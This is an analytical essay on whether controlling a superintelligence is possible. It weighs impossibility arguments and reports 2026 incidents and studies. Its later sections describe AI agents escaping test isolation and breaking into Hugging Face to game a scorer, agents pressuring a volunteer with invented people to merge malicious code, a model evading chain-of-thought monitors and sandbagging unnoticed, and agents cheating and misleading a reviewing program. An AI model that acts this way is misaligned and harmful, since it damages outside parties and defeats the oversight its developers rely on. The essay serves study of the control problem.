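*Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Rudnick's without relying on definitions. It argues that one rational agent can permanently control another only if it can continuously anticipate, model and pre-empt every countermeasure the other might use. Prison guards control prisoners without meeting this standard, because walls and locks also stop escape plans that nobody foresaw, although a sufficiently ingenious prisoner may still escape. The standard also assumes that the controlled agent wants to resist, whereas alignment aims to build a system that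 doesn't. *Against Coercion* replies that the designers of a very capable model could not tell whether they had found its real goals or a façade. If that is right, people might align a superintelligence and never be able to confirm it, which would be a serious problem but would not make control impossible.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that prediction is a more fundamental problem than alignment, because people can't know that an AI is aligned unless they can predict whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. An obvious objection is that people can know a Go program will probably win without predicting its moves, as long as they know its goal.

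Their answer is that nobody has this knowledge about advanced AI, and that there are three ways to understand an AI's "goal", none of which helps:

- The goal may just be a summary of how the system behaves, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Then anyone who claims to know the goal has already predicted the behaviour.
- Training may produce the goal. Then the builders cannot be sure which goal it produced. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may really have learned to like red, and might start painting the ground once it gets hold of some paint.
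- The builders may write the goal in directly. Nobody knows how to do this for the kind of system that might become an AGI.

Their main argument runs as follows.

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. If there were a fairly simple test that could establish for certain whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely, the system could run the test on itself.
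3. It would then know in advance how its deliberations about safety would turn out.
4. So there is no such test.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's premise that deliberation has no shortcut is compatible with the view that thought is a physical process. A scientist with a complete record of someone's brain might be able to predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the person can't use this method to avoid choosing, because working out the answer from brain states takes far more computation than deciding.

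They consider two ways to escape the argument. The test could be more complex than the AI, so that the AI could not run it. But a test that complex might itself be a general intelligence, which would need its own test. Or the AI could be built so that it cannot run the test, for example by hiding its source code from it. They regard this as ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a system that can learn almost anything except one fairly simple thing.

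A more basic difficulty is that people can know something about a result without knowing the result. Anyone can tell that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves will choose a legal one, even if nobody knows which. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a safety test only has to predict whether the outcomes are acceptable, not everything a system does. To rule out every such test, they would need to show that a system can never be certain of any safety-relevant fact about its future decisions. This is a much stronger claim than that deliberation has no shortcut.

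A system can also run the test on itself without causing a contradiction. Turing's program Contrary caused one only because it did the opposite of whatever Halts predicted. If a system learned that it would never harm anyone, it could keep deliberating about how best to help, and the prediction would still be true.

The argument applies more strongly to agents that act freely in the world, because nobody has a list of harmless actions comparable to the chess program's list of legal moves. A simple test would have to skip the reasoning that may determine whether such an agent does harm.

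*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) similarly claims that any AI advanced enough to be AGI will explore behaviour outside predictable constraints, and that this makes "perfect alignment" impossible. But unpredictable behaviour need not be dangerous, since people often surprise each other and very few ever kill anyone.

### From certainty to probability

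Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument concerns only certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence. Without giving it any thought, for example, someone can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore counts against provably safe AI, but a test could still show that an AI is very probably safe.

They still doubt that such a test would be good enough. Because the stakes are so high, they want proof that any probabilistic method's errors stay within a set margin, and they know of no method that offers this for a system likely to be generally intelligent. This demand is unusually strict, since engineers generally estimate failure rates from tests and experience. But nobody has any experience of superintelligence from which to estimate its failure rate.

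Their other reason for doubt is the good regulator theorem, which they think makes a good initial case against any probabilistic method.

### The good regulator theorem

The theorem, on which Yampolskiy also relies, comes from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it to mean that a controller must be "structurally isomorphic" to whatever it controls, so that the two match part for part. A controller for a superintelligence would then have to be at least as complex as the superintelligence, and people would have just as much reason to fear the controller.

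The theorem concerns a system that disturbances push into various states, and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and the less the outcome varies, the better the regulation. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they proved that any regulator that is as simple as possible among those that minimise entropy must be a "homomorphic image" of the system.

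The idea behind the proof is to suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways. If those responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could reduce the variation by always using one of them, so it would not have been optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator will use only one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state. This mapping from states to responses is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model of the system.

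However, this map can be very crude, because any number of states can share a response. The air in a room can be in a vast number of states, but a thermostat sorts them all into "too cold" and "warm enough". A homomorphic image is a simplified version of the system, whereas an isomorphic one matches it exactly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument requires the controller to be isomorphic to the system, which the theorem does not establish. As *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) notes, the model cannot simply be a copy of the system.

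The theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby proved their result only for regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. The original proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, but no overseer of a superintelligence would know this.

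The internal model principle from control engineering is a more rigorous result. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it, a perfect controller must contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbance. That copy can be much simpler than a copy of the system being controlled. For example, a controller can hold a car at a set speed against a steady headwind by keeping a running total of its past errors, without a model of the engine. The classical principle holds only for linear systems, and extending it to others takes further assumptions.

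Ruffini proves his own theorem without these assumptions. He measures the complexity of a record of events by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Let Δ be the amount by which a regulator reduces this complexity, and M the amount of information that the regulator and the world have in common. Given the record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2<sup>M−Δ</sup>. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this upper limit. A regulator that greatly reduces the record's complexity therefore almost certainly contains a lot of information about the world.

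This requirement depends on how much order the regulator creates, and an AI's complexity does not by itself increase the requirement. Suppose an overseer notes once a day whether an AI has stayed within its permitted limits. A year of these notes fits into 365 bits, so Δ cannot be much more than 365, however intelligent the AI is. This minimum is far less information than a copy of the AI would contain, though a real controller might need far more than the minimum.

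Virgo and colleagues replace the original theorem with a more general one. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps things within an acceptable range indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, so even this theorem sets no minimum on how simple a controller can be.

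A reasonable worry remains, because a controller must be able to tell apart any situations that call for different responses. A room may present only two such situations, but a superintelligence looking for gaps in its supervision could create an enormous number, including some that its overseers would not recognise. The number would depend on the AI and its goals, and none of these theorems provides an estimate.

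### Landry and Ellen on what machines need

Landry argues that people would die out even if all these objections succeeded and builders gave a superintelligence goals that favour people and that it wants to keep. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, has presented it on online forums as "substrate-needs convergence".

Ellen uses "AGI" in an unusual sense, to mean machinery that keeps learning and can maintain itself and make all its own parts without human help. An AI that equalled people at intellectual work but depended on human-run mines and chip factories would not qualify. The argument has five steps:

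1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones, and it also keeps learning new code. Its components therefore change over time.
2. Some components happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help components of the same kind to last or spread. These become more common, whether or not anything intended it.
3. Machines and people need different surroundings. Chip-making, for instance, involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, while human bodies can't stray far from room temperature.
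4. The machinery can detect and correct only a tiny share of its own effects on the world, but natural selection works through all of them.
5. Over time, therefore, the machinery will change the planet to suit machines, until people cannot survive there, whatever goals it started with.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts substrate-needs convergence with instrumental convergence, the more familiar idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means to them, such as more computing power. Instrumental convergence arises because a system plans how to achieve its goals, but substrate-needs convergence arises from selection and involves no plan, so choosing better goals would not be enough to prevent it.

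Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside them. The rat's far greater intelligence does not protect it. This example fits badly with Rudnick's view that control is a contest of wits. Rudnick could answer that selection happens without human intervention and so is not "significant" control, but *Toxoplasma* is further evidence that something can steer a more intelligent creature without outwitting it.

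One commenter on Ellen's posts suggested that a civilisation of machines could perhaps resist an incentive for generations, as people have. The commenter's examples were that children learn to use a toilet and that most Hindus in India have long refused to eat cows. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and can do only local damage, and that people and cows need much the same environment. Ellen added that almost every part of the machine population would have to show restraint, because a few exceptions could kill everyone.

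The same commenter also objected that some minds in some worlds could surely manage this pressure, so the argument shows at most that control is very hard in practice. Ellen answered that this would still be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right, but saying that control is very hard is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

Other commenters thought that a single aligned AI in charge of the world would foresee and prevent the drift. Selection needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like by storing extra copies. If each of three copies independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a majority vote among them goes wrong about three times in a million, and with five copies about once in 100 million.

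Ellen replies that the main source of variation is the new code that learning machinery constantly acquires, not copying errors, and that this new code has no original to compare it with. He adds that any method of removing harmful code would leave behind whatever it failed to detect, which could then spread. These are good points, but they do not show that the drift would outpace correction. That would require comparing how fast harmful variants arise and spread with how fast the machinery could find and remove them.

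Instead, Ellen relies on the claim that selection works through far more effects than any control system could measure. This is not enough, because a control system can work by measuring only what matters, as a thermostat responds to temperature without tracking each air molecule. Changes that made the Earth uninhabitable would mostly be large, such as a fall in oxygen, and so fairly easy to measure. Ellen objects that people depend on countless other conditions, and that tiny effects can grow into large ones in chaotic systems. But chaos alone does not push the world in any particular direction. Selection would have to do that over many generations of components, which might leave time to notice and respond.

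It is unclear how long the drift would take. One commenter was willing to believe that it is inevitable, but pointed out that people might accept it if it were slow enough. Landry estimates that the machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen expects rapid change partly because machines could reuse existing software and build new hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up. This suggests that machines would evolve faster than animals, but not that extinction would take 500 years rather than 50,000. Ellen also mentions that machines copy code very accurately, which would help successful code spread but would also reduce the variation that selection needs. Another reader told Ellen that he had asserted, but not proved, that evolution would overwhelm every attempt at control, and so far that criticism seems right.

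### Which kind of "unsolvable" each argument would establish

Rudnick's argument, if sound, would show only that humans cannot solve the control problem. He allows that a greater intelligence could solve it, so the argument would not show that the problem is unsolvable in principle. He also counts a human mind running on a fast enough computer as a superintelligence, so enhanced humans might be able to solve it too. If "significant" control, as he uses the term, must be certain to last, his argument would show only that perfect safety cannot be guaranteed.

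Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument would also show only that there is *no guarantee of perfect safety*. It would come much closer to showing that the control problem is *unsolvable by humans* if Conant and Ashby had proved that every controller must match what it controls part for part, but they did not prove that.

Of the three arguments, only Landry and Ellen's would make control *unsolvable in principle*, because it holds that even a superintelligence could not control its own long-term effects. However, it applies only to machinery that no longer needs people, and perhaps only over centuries. Ellen also claims, more modestly, that nobody could ever show that the risk of extinction is below an acceptable level. That would be a strong form of *no guarantee of perfect safety*, and it could be true even if the machinery never harmed anyone.

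## Experiments and incidents that bear on whether control is achievable

The proofs and arguments so far do not depend on how real AI systems behave. The evidence from real systems in 2026 is mixed. Researchers used AI to correct several known faults in other AI models, but at two organisations AI agents under test attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. Only a few experiments, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one, bear on whether humans could ever solve the control problem.

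### Using AI to correct known faults

The most encouraging results come from a test of whether AI agents can do part of an alignment researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and post the score for the others to build on.

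Chen and colleagues took care to reward real improvements. The agents had to raise the small model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero if it left any benchmark score unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model to copy a better one. A separate program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

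For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark they had not been told about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a developer with too few tests could easily conclude wrongly from a better score that the model had improved.

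The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people. These people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%.

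The contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost may be a more useful finding. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

An earlier version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer wording, "well-characterized", matters because there is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, though a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed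 their plans.

Automated research could also go wrong without any cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment work consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, which would leave developers confident in a system that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues avoided this danger by choosing faults with clear scores, so their results are weak evidence of how agents would do on fuzzier tasks.

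The study therefore shows that people can make quick progress on some parts of the problem once they can measure them. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because in the main experiments a very capable model was correcting far less capable ones.

### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

People overseeing a superintelligence would be supervising a system more capable than themselves. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI studied this problem with existing models by training a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one, including its mistakes. The stronger model usually outperformed its supervisor but did worse than it could with correct labels, and on some tasks this shortfall grew as the gap in ability between the two models widened. OpenAI called the improvement over the supervisor weak-to-strong generalisation.

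Researchers have since used AI to work on this problem too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) places this work in scalable oversight, the study of how to align models that are smarter than people.

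In a test closer to the real case, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

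These experiments count against the claim that humans can never solve the control problem, because they show that a weaker system can sometimes improve a stronger one. But the gap in capability was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on a general index and the early Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The researchers also had two advantages that nobody could count on with a superintelligence. They could check the outcome with tests they understood, and nothing suggests that the stronger model was trying to resist.

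### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to search this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct, which can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out. This works only as long as the model writes down the incriminating parts of its reasoning.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this happens less often with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need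 little reasoning.

OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misconduct about half as often as Sol. It is hard to know how much weight to give this figure, because if the flags depend partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the improvement could be misconduct that the monitors no longer catch.

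OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's longer safety document as saying that its standard tests also showed a decline in monitorability. The post says it is very likely that this kind of monitoring will no longer work within a year.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the design had not necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. They worried more that other companies might copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work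 on an industry standard.

Companies can choose designs that keep reasoning readable, though this may reduce performance. If they stopped doing so, they would lose one of their best tools before they had a replacement. That would make the control problem less likely to be solved in time, but it would not show that control is impossible.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

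The new model was better at finishing complex tasks, which may be part of the explanation, because a more persistent agent may be more likely to treat a limit as another obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up too early, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

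The episode shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, even at a company trying to improve it, and that OpenAI's tests could detect the decline. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI meant to keep the same underlying model, look for the cause and train it to behave correctly, which suggests the company expected to be able to fix the problem.

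The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate when the safety company Gray Swan tested how often models cheat to get a good score on a task. It cheated 0.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating is not quite the fault that stopped GPT-6.1, so this result does not prove that OpenAI fixed that fault. But such large differences suggest that much of today's misconduct depends on how companies train their models, and that some companies could already do much better.

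### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but many of them found a way to communicate, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident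 and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their behaviour was more like cheating in an exam than a revolt, but it harmed an outside company. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in regardless, so making sure they understood the rules would not have been enough to prevent it.

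Much of the failure was ordinary negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had first appeared in the company's research systems more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI later confirmed that it then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anyone using the incident as evidence that control is impossible would need to show that a more careful company would have failed too.

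Even so, the number of agents involved is concerning. Anthropic researchers found in experiments that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. METR's investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts of AI activity to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

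METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most for judging whether better methods would have prevented the attack.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In the same month, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against outsiders. These agents did not have to escape, because AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters to see what they could do at their most capable.

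AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

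AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in the instructions sometimes made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. But these mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI (2026) followed up in October by investigating how alignment failures had contributed.

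It is unclear how often agents would do this in ordinary use, or whether these agents knew that their targets were real. If they believed they were in a simulation, they might have behaved differently had they known otherwise, which would make the incident less alarming in one respect. But their mistake would also mean that developers cannot rely on an agent to recognise when its actions have real consequences.

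Control partly worked here, in that people stopped the worst outcomes. But AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because stopping them depended on alert humans rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### From present systems to stronger ones

Few people now dispute that the control problem is unsolved. In September, OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Engadget, the company has also written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

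The failures of 2026 fall far short of showing that the control problem is unsolvable. They had specific causes, such as impossible tasks, missed warnings and loose network controls, and developers can address all of these. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence of impossibility if it continued in the same way after methods had improved, and if someone could explain why. So far some measures have improved and others have got worse.

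Success with present systems is just as hard to extrapolate. People can still check most of what current models do, and a method that relies on such checks may stop working when people can no longer make them. Testing also becomes harder. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, so it relies on a limited set of tests, and that more capable models are better at noticing when a situation is artificial. A November 2026 Anthropic paper warns that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

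Even a perfect test record is limited evidence that a system can be controlled. If a system completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If it then performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful for a system that might be deceiving its testers.

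People most want to know whether a system that could take power from humans would do so. Testing this directly would require giving it a real opportunity, and if it took power, people might not get another chance to run the test. They could offer a fake opportunity instead, but a system intelligent enough to be worth testing might recognize the fake and behave well. A good result therefore might not distinguish an aligned system from a patient, hostile one.

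Supporters of gradual development reply that people can learn a great deal before that point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. When the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, the model misbehaved in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from the failures, and improved its training and monitoring. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

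OpenAI has also compared behaviour in tests and in ordinary use more directly. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in ordinary use. These results come from one company and from models that could not have taken over anything, but they are evidence that test results have some value.

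Automated research could strengthen this kind of evidence. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using large numbers of AI researchers to test evaluation methods, including those for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned. If each system were only slightly more capable than the one that helped check it, as with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, people might never need to rely on a method far outside the range where they had tested it.

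This plan has two difficulties. First, developers keep correcting the misconduct they can see, so a model will tend to look better over time whether or not its hidden misconduct is declining. Second, however small the steps are, one of them will produce a system that can prevent its own correction. All the earlier evidence comes from systems that people could still switch off and retrain, so its value depends on whether a system would behave much the same once it could resist both.

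## Whether delay follows from pessimism, and abandonment from unsolvability

The case for delay requires both pessimism about control today and the claim that people who wait will be likelier to have a solution by the time somebody builds a superintelligence. Campaigners usually make the second claim openly. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause "buys us time to think". The case for abandonment also needs more than the claim that humans cannot control a superintelligence, because some other option could still be better than never building one.

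### When more time would help

If control is *unsolved in time*, it follows almost immediately that delay would help, because a long enough delay removes the problem. If control is *unsolvable by humans*, ordinary researchers could work for a thousand years without success, and delay helps only if it lasts until somebody more capable takes over. If control is *unsolvable in principle*, delay only postpones the disaster.

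Delay would still have value even if a superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it arrived. A 30-year delay would give people now alive up to 30 more years, and economic models can put a value on those years. But the same reason for waiting would apply again when the 30 years were over, so anyone who relies on it is in effect supporting abandonment through repeated delays.

Delay can also fail to help when a solution exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, describe a "hardware overhang", in which computing power keeps growing while nobody has the software for AGI. Whoever then found the software could run thousands or millions of copies at once. The survey also reports an argument for developing AGI early, while the tools and hardware are still primitive enough to keep progress slow. This is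 a much stronger objection to a pause on AI research alone than to one that also covers chips.

For a delay to improve the odds, research on safety must also gain on research that makes AI more capable, and Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people often can't tell which kind of progress to encourage. Better communication networks, for instance, might make an AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach, or might make the machines harder to attack.

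Yampolskiy dismisses the premise. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that experts tend to promise a solution if someone gives them more money, more time and a smarter team, and that people without technical training show more common sense. His dismissal is consistent with his belief that no solution exists, but it isn't evidence for that belief, because researchers have also asked for more time and money before solving many hard problems.

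### Hunt's pause and Yudkowsky's shutdown

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argues for a pause because he believes advanced AI cannot be controlled. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article written before GPT-5 existed, he relies on Yampolskiy's work for the claim that the control problem has no solution. He adds that AGI would probably become superintelligent almost overnight and would then exploit any hole in a safeguard that was only probably secure. He concludes that the world should pause work on the most advanced models while it collectively debates safety. In the magazine Nautilus, he and Yampolskiy compare building merely "safer" AI to playing Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber. They also recommend a pause, so that people can consider the consequences.

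These premises support abandoning advanced AI rather than pausing it. If no solution exists, debate during a pause can't find one, and the danger will be the same when the pause ends. Hunt himself asks what would happen if real solutions never came. His answer, that people would have summoned a demon they could not send back, is a reason never to build advanced AI.

On a more charitable reading, the debate might be about whether to build superintelligence at all, and the pause would give everyone else time to reach the conclusion Hunt has already reached. This makes sense, and a temporary halt may be much easier to get than a permanent one. But ending the pause then depends on a political decision, and neither article explains what should happen if the public debates the matter and votes to go ahead.

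Yampolskiy has since told The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. His conclusion now fits his premise that such AI cannot be controlled, whether or not that premise is true.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, has called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of the largest AI projects, which is far more drastic than Hunt's pause. Yet in his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that he was not claiming anything about "things that are impossible in principle", only that humanity was not on course to solve the problem in time, on the first critical try. The online essay *The Control Problem* quotes this disclaimer.

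Yudkowsky thinks the control problem is solvable, yet he wants a longer halt than Yampolskiy, who thinks it is not. This is reasonable on Yudkowsky's premises, because a solution could take many decades and humanity gets only one attempt. The severity of the policy someone recommends is therefore a poor guide to which argument they accept. A better guide is what they would count as a reason to resume development. A proven method of control ought to satisfy Yudkowsky, whereas Yampolskiy would assume that the proof contained a mistake.

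Rudnick argues that humans cannot possibly solve the control problem. He ends by saying that people must make superintelligence safe before they invent it, and that solving the control problem is step zero. Together these claims imply that nobody should ever invent superintelligence, but he does not say so.

### What "the only effective response" assumes

To get from unsolvability to abandonment as the *only* effective response, one has to assume four further things:

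- an uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic;
- partial control would not be enough;
- there is no other acceptable course, such as building weaker systems or waiting for more capable overseers;
- people can actually carry out the abandonment.

The first assumption is weaker than it looks, even by Yampolskiy's account. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he describes one possible outcome in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but some might prefer it to the present.

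Haider reviews a related dispute between Mark Waser, who writes on machine ethics, and Stuart Armstrong. Waser thinks principles such as fairness and non-harm tend to reinforce themselves because they make cooperation stable, so an AI with even rudimentary ethics would drift towards better ethics. Armstrong replies that an AI pursuing a goal could know every moral fact and ignore any that interfered with that goal. Waser's mechanism also depends on the AI gaining something from cooperation with people, which becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

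Defenders of abandonment don't need to win this dispute. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that some undiscovered link between intelligence and virtue might make advanced AI harmless, but they would still call the system unsafe if nobody knew about the link before switching it on. On this view, defenders need only claim that nobody could know in advance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be harmless, which is much easier to defend. That claim justifies a ban only if the builders carry the burden of proof, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold they do.

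Someone could also want to give up AGI while fully expecting engineers to learn how to control it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that many of the dangers would remain even if people solved alignment. AGI could concentrate power in a handful of companies, or provoke a war if one state feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Accepting imperfect containment

Haider starts from much the same impossibility results as Yampolskiy but recommends something quite different. Haider argues that since nobody can contain a superintelligence completely, people should stop trying to and put their money and computing power into detecting and correcting departures from expected behaviour. This would involve monitoring systems while they run and keeping humans in a position to intervene. The advice is for a world in which superintelligence arrives anyway. Haider also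 hopes that early warnings will stop people from rushing to build it.

The theorems rule out only certainty, so they do not favour either author. Haider's argument also requires that people can reduce the risk to a manageable level, while Yampolskiy's requires that they cannot, and neither author proves the claim they need.

Hunt's point about holes is the best argument for Yampolskiy's position. A small gap in a safeguard matters little if problems arise at random, but an AI searching for a way past could find it, so a safeguard that covers 99% of cases might fail almost every time. Imperfect containment is therefore a decent plan for a system whose goals mostly match its builders', but a bad one for a system whose goals don't. Keeping humans in a position to intervene also assumes that they would recognise a harmful plan in time, which people doubt they could do with a superintelligence.

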